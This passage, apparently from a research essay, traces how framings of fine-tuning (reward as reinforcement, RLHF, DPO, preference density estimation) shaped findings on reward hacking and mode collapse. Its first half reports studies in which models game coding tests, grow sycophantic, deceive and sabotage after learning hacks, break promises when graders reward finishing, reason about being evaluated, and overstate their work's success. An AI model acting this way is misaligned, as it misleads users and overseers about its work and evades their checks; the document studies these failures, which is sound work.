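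The substitution is a good test of Cotra's scenario. The scenario is still a possible hypothesis, since a model could learn to pursue whatever had led to reinforcement. But the neutral wording makes it clearer that we still need to explain why the model would learn that goal rather than one of the many others that fit the same training.

### What pretraining changes

In 2025 Turner revised his answer about the blue walls. He wrote that in 2022 he had not understood that pretraining would allow thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning. He also wrote that learning from human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts", and that the question was still empirical.

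The robot in the trash example starts with no concept of reward, so training cannot strengthen one. A language model's pretraining data probably includes reinforcement learning textbooks and forum arguments about wireheading, so the model can write "the grader probably checks for this" from the start of fine-tuning. If answers that begin that way score better, the policy gradient makes that reasoning more common. Turner's second claim, that reward strengthens whatever led to it, then counts against his first.

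This is unusually direct evidence that a framing hid a failure, because the person who held the view reports what he missed and why. The trouble came from imagining a learner that starts from nothing, a natural habit for people who had worked with games and simulators, more than from the idea of reward as an update signal. Unlike the plain policy gradient, the Bayesian formula has a term for the starting model, and Hubinger and colleagues, who relied on that formula, were already asking in 2023 what a pretrained model might imitate.

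This is still one person's recollection, and Turner had not completely overlooked pretraining. He acknowledges in the essay that starting from a language model changes the initial computations in a way he hadn't yet tried to analyse. The case fits the weak form of the thesis, since Turner already accepted that a model that pursued reward would be a problem and needed persuading only that it was likely.

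### Correct labels and a bad lesson

His second claim also led to an experiment. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to cheat from training that reinforced only honest answers. Turner, who mentored the project, had suggested it could.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems and some tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by making a special exception for the faulty test, which the researchers counted as a hack. The model hacked 28% of the time when the system prompt urged it to pass the tests even by making such exceptions. The researchers removed the hacks with an automated judge, caught two or three more by hand, and kept 146 honest answers. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers without the urging in the prompt, and it hacked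 significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Hacking fell when they kept the urging in the prompt during training.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of the tests was wrong in 20%. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer, so the model learned to think about passing tests even without being prompted to, and some of that thinking led to a hack.

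Among other OpenAI models, training on the same 146 texts made GPT-4o hack more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hack less. Every model hacked more after this training than after training with the urging left in.

The labels were correct, but the effect came from sampling answers under one prompt and training on them under another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model samples and trains under the same prompt, a small policy gradient step with a correct reward should raise the expected share of honest answers. The researchers say the change of prompt is almost certainly not why leading models cheat. They also didn't test training on the answers alone, without the reasoning. Azarbal and others later adapted the method as a remedy. They sampled answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trained the model on them under prompts that tolerate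 it.

Turner called the result a win for his way of thinking about reward, but readers disagreed about how much credit his view deserved. One pointed out that people had worried well before 2022 about models that earn reward for the wrong reasons. Another thought the experiment tested a weaker claim than Turner's, because it showed that training strengthens reasoning the model has written down, whereas his claim was about the computation inside the network. A gradient update tends to make whichever change most easily raises a text's probability, and that change could strengthen a different computation from the one that produced the text.

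A third reader said that many people could have guessed the result from a description of the experiment, but that the framing had helped with the hard part, which was thinking of the experiment. This is good evidence for the weak form of the thesis, because the framing came three years before the result and Turner's account of how he got from one to the other is on record.

### How far a hack spreads

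*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examined what a model learns when the reward favours cheating. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on environments from Anthropic's production training where cheating could succeed. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to act deceptively and destructively in situations that had little to do with passing tests. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still learned to cheat but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

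That last result is hard to explain if the reward alone determines what a model learns, because the same cheating earned the same score with or without permission. It makes more sense if training strengthens the thinking behind an action, since a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, while one that cheats without it is practising something closer to deceit. Later work found that giving permission can still leave some unwanted behaviour.

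*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model on one hack can also increase a quite different one. Training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call this sort of transfer "portable proxy optimization", in which a tendency to exploit the evaluator persists when the particular exploit changes.

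In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), giving a model a good character first did not prevent reward hacking. Researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to follow a set of rules or values, then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacks. They measured hacking on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. Turner had told researchers to concentrate on growing good cognition, but by his own account of reward, later training can wear away what earlier training built.

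### Do models think about their reward?

All these experiments are compatible with a model that has bad habits but no interest in reward itself. In OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examine whether models think about reward. They followed o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, through part of its reinforcement learning, before it had any safety training. They report how often it reasoned about grading or monitoring outside the prompt's scenario.

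This reasoning became more common on both safety and capability tests. Explicit remarks that a task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on the safety tests but stayed at zero on the capability tests. In one environment, the share of runs with such thoughts rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant, so the increase wasn't just a result of the model writing more.

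Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran some of Anthropic's evaluations and saw no sign of the wider misbehaviour that Anthropic had found. Successful reward hacking had stayed very rare during this part of training, so the model seems to have become more focused on its grader without learning to cheat it.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests whether the model uses any hint in its prompt. The model exploited a hint about scoring when the relevant field was called "reward", and did so increasingly over training when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss". This suggests the model was responding to the idea of reward and not just to a conspicuous number.

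However, a model's written reasoning may not drive its choices, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the model's beliefs and watched what it did. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the automated grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another; in the other copy's, these preferences were swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave. A model that served its users would follow the users' preference in both cases, while a model that sought reward would follow the grader's.

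The two preferences had to conflict because, in earlier trials with only one stated preference, models inferred that anyone else they were trying to please would share it. Adding the conflict brings the experiment close to Turner's test, in which an agent must choose between the reward and the task.

The researchers applied this to four stages of o3's training, with 36 fine-tuned versions of each, and measured coding style on 14 evaluations. The grader's preference influenced the model more as training progressed. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to authority in general.

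They also tried a more serious choice. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set these were reversed. This is how often it broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
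|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about two at the early stage and nearly 70 at the late stage. The late model's 87% rate was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The model became more honest, apparently because it expected honesty to be rewarded.

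Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version trained to hack, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents didn't mention the hacks, so at least gpt-oss-120b had probably learned something more general than a few specific hacks.

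The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The documents also took a lot of trial and error, so if another model showed no effect, it would be hard to know whether the model or the method was responsible. The test can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses it as a means to something else. Turner's claim that models won't *mainly* value reward could therefore still be true, but his advice not to reason from reward-seeking models has held up less well.

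His essay did contain one explanation of why they might appear. If training covers many kinds of task, it may strengthen thinking about reward on all of them, while it strengthens a habit that helps with only one kind on that kind alone. With 100 equally common kinds of task, thinking about reward would have up to 100 times as many chances to be strengthened. *Physics of RL* develops a toy model of this. The advantage depends on whether what a model learns about one grader carries over to the next, and more specific drives might still become dominant if they lead the model to good strategies faster.

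*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the misbehaviour users see may not be the pursuit of reward. It distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A model with a reflex keeps doing what used to earn reward even when the reason for doing it has gone. For example, a coding assistant may keep overstating how successful its work is after the user has made clear that this is unwelcome and the model has agreed. A model that was trying to please its judge would stop. A researcher who had worked on the belief experiments replied that models demonstrably adapt to what they think the grader wants. The post's author already accepted that, and thought that models do both.

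A trained reflex and the pursuit of reward need different fixes. A developer can train away a reflex by rewarding something else, but a model that pursues reward may only learn what this particular grader rewards. OpenAI's figures for o3 after safety training don't show which kind of change took place. In one test, the share of runs with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, while in another it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether even the larger drop meant that the model had stopped thinking this way or had only stopped writing it down.

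## 2022 to 2024: mode collapse blamed on a method that had not been used

In November 2022, four months after Turner's essay, janus published a forum post called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". It was about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model whose answers varied much less than those of davinci, an older model without fine-tuning. The post attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but OpenAI hadn't used reinforcement learning to train text-davinci-002. Janus took the term "mode collapse" from work on GANs, a type of image generator, and the post made it popular among people who study language models.

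### Bugs and random numbers

When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it kept answering that there is no single answer and that each individual must decide. According to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the model often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. If janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, the new text usually fit the change but then returned to the same conclusion, sometimes word for word. Janus called these endings attractors and found nothing like them in davinci.

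Random numbers gave a cleaner test. When asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42. Text-davinci-002's top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of between 10% and 70% depending on the prompt. People are also bad at picking random numbers, so a model that imitates them might be biased too. Janus therefore tried prompts in which a speaker reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. It gave a fairly flat distribution only when the prompt looked like a session with a Python interpreter.

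Some readers suspected that text-davinci-002 was just davinci sampled at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. If so, raising the temperature should have restored the variety. Raising it to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent without first becoming more varied.

The bugs example was weaker evidence of mode collapse than it looked. A reader who repeated it at temperature 1 found that the model said bugs were real about half the time. It began with "There", as in "There is no simple answer", only 36% of the time, while another reader had guessed 90% from the post. When asked to answer clearly and concisely, the model gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time.

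### A model that should always say "probably"

Christiano replied that much of this narrowness was intended. OpenAI wanted text-davinci-002 to do what the user asked as well as it could, not to sample from possible worlds. If a user asks whether something is true and the model assigns it a probability of 80%, the answer should be "Probably" every time. Answering "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% would give one user in five the less likely answer.

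This works for factual questions but not for the die, and Christiano didn't claim otherwise. He pointed out that a reward model's score for an answer can't depend on how often the language model gives it, although people's preferences do, for example when they sample several answers and choose the best. He thought a model could still learn to randomise sensibly in the limit, but might need orders of magnitude more human labels.

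Another commenter noted that developers had chosen the strength of the KL penalty for one OpenAI model by asking people how factual its answers were. If evaluators saw three story ideas from each model instead of one answer, they would probably choose a setting that preserved more variety. Both replies treat narrowness as a failure for some uses and a success for others, much as participants did in the argument over Bayesian inference.

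### The correction

On 19 November, janus announced in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model, and cut "due to RLHF" from the original title. OpenAI had said in a sidenote to a blog post that its public models used a "similar but slightly different" method. Its documentation soon described this as supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The next model, text-davinci-003, did use reinforcement learning, with PPO and a reward model, according to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

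Janus had spent months telling dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected. The theory made the mistake more convincing. A model trained to predict text does best when its probabilities match the data, so extreme confidence in one random number seemed unlikely to come from supervised training. By contrast, janus wrote, "it makes sense that RL kills entropy".

Janus had first guessed that the model overfitted to cautious answers about controversial questions during supervised fine-tuning. That explanation seemed insufficient once similar behaviour appeared in a very different kind of text, a story narrated by a lawyer for Google's LaMDA chatbot. The narrator kept leaving just as the story was getting started.

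Different ideas led people to notice the failure and to explain it. Janus had written a lot of fiction with base models and expected each sample to open up a different possible world, which is close to thinking of the model as a distribution. The sameness of the samples stood out against that expectation. Reinforcement learning then seemed to explain the sameness so well that people didn't check whether OpenAI had used it. This agrees with Brewer and Loschky's view that theory has most of its influence when people interpret data. The explanation also affected how important the observation seemed. The person who had selected the post for wider attention on the forum later wrote that they probably wouldn't have done so if they had known that reinforcement learning hadn't been used.

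The two training methods are closer than their names suggest, though. Suppose the reward is 1 for an output that raters score 7 out of 7 and 0 for any other. The policy gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)\nabla\log\pi(x)]=P(r=1)\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(x)\mid r(x)=1]$$

which points in the same direction as supervised training on the accepted outputs. Reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples as the model changes, while supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set. But Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the rated samples for text-davinci-002 came from "a mix of previously trained models", so the process may have involved several rounds.

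Repeated rounds of supervised training on highly rated samples can remove variety without any reinforcement learning. Suppose two answers are equally common at first, and raters give full marks to one 60% of the time and to the other 40%. If each round trains a new model on the last model's samples that got full marks, the first answer makes up 60% of answers after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Some of the earlier models may also have been trained with reinforcement learning, in which case supervised training on their samples could have copied their lack of variety.

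### Comparing entropy

In March 2023 researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They compared a base model with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 by measuring the entropy of the next token after prompts that called for a random number. The entropy would be 4.6 nats if all 101 numbers were equally likely and zero if one number had all the probability. OpenAI's interface didn't return every token's probability, so they could only give a range for each entropy.

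Unlike its predecessor, text-davinci-003 was not biased toward 97. The researchers then compared the models on four prompts, two from janus's post and two that imitated a Python session and a command line. The base model, davinci, did not consistently have higher entropy than the fine-tuned models. On another prompt, it had the lowest entropy of the three models.

They also gave davinci the beginning of the lawyer story. A character left in six of the ten continuations, and three other continuations became repetitive. So davinci, which had not been fine-tuned, reproduced much of the behaviour that had convinced janus that something strange was going on. However, they sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's outputs more alike.

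They argued on theoretical grounds that the KL penalty limits how far a model's entropy can fall, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. They conceded that the bound might be too loose to matter, and it probably is for this task. Moving from an even spread over 101 numbers to always answering 97 requires a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats, less than half of what Gao and colleagues reached in their over-optimisation study.

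Commenters pointed out that davinci was not the base model for the other two. When the researchers added the right one, code-davinci-002, they no longer had a case where the base model clearly had the lowest entropy. One commenter raised a more serious objection, that next-token entropy misses similarities over longer stretches of text. A model could have many possible next words at every point and still end every story at a wedding. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poems much less varied than text-davinci-002's, and thought janus might be "right for the wrong reasons". One of the researchers had already tried comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, but had given up because similar texts had embeddings that were far apart.

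After OpenAI released its technical report on GPT-4, the researchers added a note to their earlier post. They wrote that the report showed that reinforcement learning had made the model's probabilities less well calibrated and lower in entropy. They still knew of no strong argument that reinforcement learning should narrow a model's outputs more than other fine-tuning does.

### Measuring whole summaries

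OpenAI's models differed in more than their training method, so a fair comparison required training new ones. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024, first released in 2023), using Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to summarise Reddit posts, then trained the resulting model further with PPO against a reward model based on about 64,000 comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each model and measured how much the summaries varied in wording and meaning, and how often they contradicted one another.

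After reinforcement learning, the summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning, but the rate of contradictions did not change meaningfully. Kirk and colleagues also compared one summary from each of many posts, to test whether a model sounds the same whatever the input. Reinforcement learning reduced this variety too, but only slightly. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model did not reduce wording or meaning diversity across posts, so the use of a reward model doesn't by itself explain the drop.

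Strengthening the KL penalty reduced the variety of summaries for a given post, although it should have kept the model closer to its more varied supervised starting point. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for the ideal policy and suggests that the path training takes affects the result.

These results contradict the Conjecture test less than they seem to. Conjecture measured one token, while Kirk and colleagues measured whole summaries. Conjecture also included a base model, whereas the summary experiment compared reinforcement learning only with supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much variety the supervised stage had already removed. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell) nevertheless cites the summary experiment as evidence that supervised models don't lose diversity.

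Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity on a second task, following instructions. They suspected that their measures worked badly on long answers. Another possible reason is that the supervised model for this task was trained on outputs from text-davinci-003, and may have picked up the effects of that model's reinforcement learning. The same problem complicates the case of text-davinci-002.

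*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) measured the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of finished outputs at each stage of a controlled pipeline. It found that supervised and reward-based training affect one differently from the other, so a test of one can't settle a dispute about the other. But later papers cite it in support of different accounts of the cause. *SED-SFT* (2026) cites it for collapse under supervised fine-tuning, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites it for collapse at the reward stage.

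### The same methods with different data

More recent pipelines often include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Mind the Gap* (2025) followed two generations of OLMo, a family of open models, and found that DPO reduced diversity much more than supervised fine-tuning did. Karouzos and colleagues examined three versions of the newer Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and got a different result. The figures show the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

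| Version | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same methods in the same order but lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, since Think learned from the reasoning of just two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's supervised stage started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered some of its variety. The reinforcement learning mostly used checkable answers, so the high figure for RL-Zero doesn't rule out reinforcement learning from human preferences as a cause of lost variety.

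The choice of measure could have reversed the conclusion. Think's stories became more varied in wording, with the score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but less varied in meaning, with the score falling from 0.54 to 0.20. An automated judge still preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time, so a developer who judged one story at a time would have seen only an improvement.

Supervised training doesn't always make a model's outputs less varied, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out more varied than the target data and others less, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring both closer to the data's level of variety.

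### Raters who prefer the familiar

All these studies are about which stage of training removes variety. But the raters' choices may favour sameness from the start. A commenter on janus's post had suggested, for example, that ChatGPT learned to write rhyming verse even when users asked it not to, because most raters find rhyme easier to judge than free verse.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, turned a similar idea into a formula. They assume that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better, and use the reference model's probability as a measure of familiarity. The reward is then

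$$r(x)=r_{\text{true}}(x)+\alpha\log\pi_0(x)$$

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the ideal solution of KL-regularised reinforcement learning gives

$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\big(r_{\text{true}}(x)/\beta\big)$$

In Bayesian terms, the prior counts twice, once as the prior and again as part of the evidence. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% under the reference model. With no bias, training doesn't change these probabilities. If α equals β, training squares them, and after rescaling they become 78%, 20% and 2%. The same shift would occur even if the reward model predicted the raters' choices perfectly, because the bias is in the choices themselves.

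Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more familiar answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the reference model. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of how large it is in training. The estimates use log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. If the per-token figure is an average, the equivalent α for a 100-token answer is about a hundredth as large.

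*Verbalized Sampling* proposes leaving the model unchanged and asking it for several answers with a probability for each. It reports that this increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Much of the lost variety must therefore still have been in the model. The probabilities may add little, however. On a four-point scale, people rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list, and 3.01 when it added probabilities.

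In 2026, researchers still disagreed about the main cause of mode collapse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (November 2026) summarises some work that attributes it to raters' preference for familiar text and other work that attributes it to DPO. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward, and argues that faulty rewards can't fully explain why collapse persists after careful tuning.

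*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that stories converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening even after training designed to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to training that exploits and amplifies hidden preferences in the reward signal. That explanation treats the loss of variety as reward hacking, as Jaques and colleagues did in 2016 when their network kept writing the molecule "N".

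## 2023 to 2024: human comparisons as density estimation

The claim that raters favour familiar text concerns how people turn preferences into choices. In November 2023, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind based a fourth description of fine-tuning on that question. They treated the raters' choices as data from which training estimates a probability distribution. Earlier that year, another group had published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. DPO fits the new description well, but it made one familiar failure harder to see.

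### Training without a reward model

The formula for the ideal policy in KL-regularised reinforcement learning gives a policy for any reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved it for the reward instead:

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$$

Nobody can compute Z exactly, but the usual model of raters, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only the difference between two rewards. It gives the probability that a rater picks text A over text B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* gives a loss that depends only on that model, the reference model and the comparisons:

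$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_w)}{\pi_0(x_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_l)}{\pi_0(x_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here x_w is the answer the rater chose and x_l is the one they rejected. Developers can minimise this loss like any supervised loss, without sampling from the model during training. Each step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the step is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without that weighting.

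Suppose raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, or three-to-one odds. With β at 1, the loss is lowest when the model has tripled the odds of A against B relative to the reference model. With β at 0.1, the model has to multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. So a moderate preference can require a very large change in the model.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, and it matched or beat PPO on summaries and dialogue. It was also much simpler to run. The paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" because β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities acts as a reward without a separate network to compute it.

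### What a reward model estimates

Dumoulin and colleagues started from the Luce choice rule, a model of decisions from mathematical psychology. It supposes that a rater has an implicit preference distribution p* over texts and picks between two of them in proportion to their probabilities:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(A)+p^*(B)}$$

A rater whose distribution assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to A, B and C would pick A over B two thirds of the time and B over C three quarters of the time.

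The Bradley–Terry model has the same form, with exp(r(x)) in place of p*(x). If a reward model predicts every choice correctly, then r(A) − r(B) must equal log p*(A) − log p*(B) for every pair. The difference between r(x) and log p*(x) is then the same for all texts, so

$$r(x)=\log p^*(x)+\text{constant}$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data and comparisons that cover every pair of texts. Dumoulin and colleagues tested it with a simulated rater who compared numbers between −10 and 10 and had a preference distribution with two peaks. A small network trained on 32,768 comparisons closely recovered that distribution. They wrote that a reward model "secretly learns the annotator's implicit preference distribution", a play on the claim that a language model is secretly a reward model.

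On this view, a model should produce texts in the proportions p* gives them, whereas a policy that maximises log p*(x) always produces the rater's single favourite text. A developer who wants p* itself can set the reward equal to log π(x) and train on the comparisons directly. The best possible model is then p*, and training needs no reinforcement learning or penalty.

Matching p* may not be the right goal for a developer. The DPO paper gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Dumoulin and colleagues also concede that the preference distribution may not be a good policy.

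### Where DPO ends up

DPO does not recover p* from a rater who follows the Luce rule. At the optimum, its implicit reward must equal log p*(x) up to a constant, so β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) = log p*(x) + constant, which gives

$$\pi(x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(x)\,p^*(x)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, training on the choices of the rater above produces a model that matches p* at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the model gives A 99.9% of the time, and at β = 4 it gives A 40% of the time. Dumoulin and colleagues trained models with β at 1, 4 and 16 on their simulated rater's choices, and the results followed the formula.

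Now suppose that the reference model also gives the three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, matching the rater's proportions. With β at 1, DPO squares these probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%, just as the bias towards familiar text did with the three jokes. Training therefore narrows the model even though it already matched the rater's proportions.

But the rater may instead be discounting how fluent or ordinary each answer is and judging only how much it improves on the reference model. A rater of this kind who picks A over B two thirds of the time, and B over C three quarters of the time, has an ideal distribution of 78%, 20% and 2%, which DPO has matched exactly. The comparisons and the trained model are identical in the two cases, so whether training succeeded depends on an assumption about the rater that more comparisons of the same kind can't test. This is one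 of the clearest mathematical examples of the strong form of the thesis, although a developer could settle the question in other ways, such as asking people how often they would like to see each answer.

### Lukewarm coffee

Dumoulin and colleagues define annotator misspecification as an unintended mismatch between how raters choose and how the training method assumes they choose. In their first example, two raters judge coffee served at different temperatures. One likes it iced and the other likes it hot. For each comparison, the simulation picks one rater and two cup temperatures at random, then records which cup the rater preferred but not which rater made the choice.

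To see the mechanism, suppose there are only three temperatures, and the two raters are equally common and follow the Luce rule with the preferences in the first two rows.

| | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who likes it iced | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Rater who likes it hot | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Average of the two | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% |
| Estimate from their mixed choices | 33.5% | 33% | 33.5% |

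Between iced and lukewarm coffee, the first rater chooses iced 91% of the time and the second chooses it 10% of the time, for an average of 50.5%. The other pairs also average close to 50%. A reward model that assumes a single rater therefore scores all three cups almost equally, and it gives lukewarm coffee a third of the probability although each rater gives it only 9%. Averaging the raters' choices gives a different result from averaging their tastes. One person who liked both iced and hot coffee would choose iced over lukewarm 83% of the time, and training on that person's choices would recover the third row.

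In the full experiment, which used a continuous range of temperatures, the trained model produced lukewarm coffee, which neither rater liked. More data would not have helped, because the model was built on a wrong assumption. Dumoulin and colleagues fixed this by fitting two preference distributions at once, which recovered both tastes without a record of who made each choice. However, they had to know in advance that there were two groups, and the same fix failed on text.

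### Short, long and medium sentences

For the test on text, they trained three small language models on sentences from a standard corpus: one on sentences of every length up to 50 tokens, one on sentences of 20 tokens or fewer, and one on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. They then used the short-sentence and long-sentence models as simulated raters, taking each model's probabilities as that rater's preference distribution.

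The plain Luce rule caused a problem even before raters were mixed. Under it, the rater modelled on long sentences preferred a short sentence to a long one 97% of the time, because there are vastly more possible long sentences than short ones and each long one gets a tiny share of the probability. Suppose a model writes a short sentence only once in a million attempts, and that there are 10¹⁵ possible short sentences and 10³⁵ long ones. A typical short sentence then has a probability of 10⁻²¹ and a typical long one about 10⁻³⁵. The Luce rule depends only on the probabilities of the two sentences being compared, so the rater almost always picks the short one.

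Sensible people don't choose this way, and real raters tend, if anything, to favour longer answers slightly. Dumoulin and colleagues therefore replaced each sentence's probability with its geometric mean per token, p*(x) raised to the power 1/length. The long-sentence rater then preferred the short sentence only 5% of the time. The rater modelled on all lengths preferred it 36% of the time, down from 99%, and the short-sentence rater still chose it almost every time.

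The two raters then judged 32,768 pairs using the length-normalised rule, with one rater picked at random for each pair. The model trained on these choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater's own model did. When a single simulated rater who liked both short and long sentences judged the pairs instead, the trained model wrote both and mostly avoided medium-length ones.

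These experiments show that the failure can happen in text, but not how often it does. Every rater was a network following a known rule, and their tastes were far apart. A compromise can also be reasonable. If one person prefers sentences of 15 tokens and another prefers 35, both might be fairly happy with 25, though a compromise on coffee is less likely to satisfy both.

### Why reinforcement learning made this easy to miss

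A reinforcement learning problem starts with a reward function, r(x), which doesn't take the rater as an input. The Bradley–Terry model then looks like a way to estimate that function from noisy data, and disagreement between raters looks like the noise. Raters in early projects agreed only about 70% of the time, so a reward model that predicts near-even odds for many pairs would not surprise researchers. In the coffee example, the model predicts even odds for every pair because two people's firm, opposite preferences average out to indifference.

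The usual tests don't catch the problem either. The policy that serves lukewarm coffee gets practically as much reward as any other, so nothing looks wrong with the optimiser. An auditor won't find an exploit, because the error is in the reward model before anyone optimises against it. Gao and colleagues could not have detected it in their study of over-optimisation, since they used a single gold model in place of all the raters. In the density framing, by contrast, a researcher must first write down how the choices arose, using a formula that begins with a rater.

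Researchers outside the density framing had already asked similar questions about how raters choose, without giving up the idea of reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a reinforcement learning paper, appeared 17 months before the work of Dumoulin and colleagues. Researchers usually assumed that raters compare two stretches of behaviour by adding up the reward in each. The paper proposed that raters instead judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. It proved that the regret model identifies the optimal policies when given unlimited choices made by regret, and that the standard model can fail to do so even with unlimited choices made by the standard rule. The regret model also did better on choices made by real people.

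That paper was about the rule and did not deal with raters who disagree. Korbak and colleagues had already doubted in 2022 that a single true reward exists, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studied "hidden context", information that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data. It came out a month after the density paper and cites it, so it is weak evidence of independent discovery. On dates alone, we can't credit the density framing with the suspicion that models of raters were wrong. Its more distinctive contribution is the prediction that training will settle on something no rater likes, which follows almost directly from writing the two mixtures side by side.

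### The reward model disappears, and the failure stays

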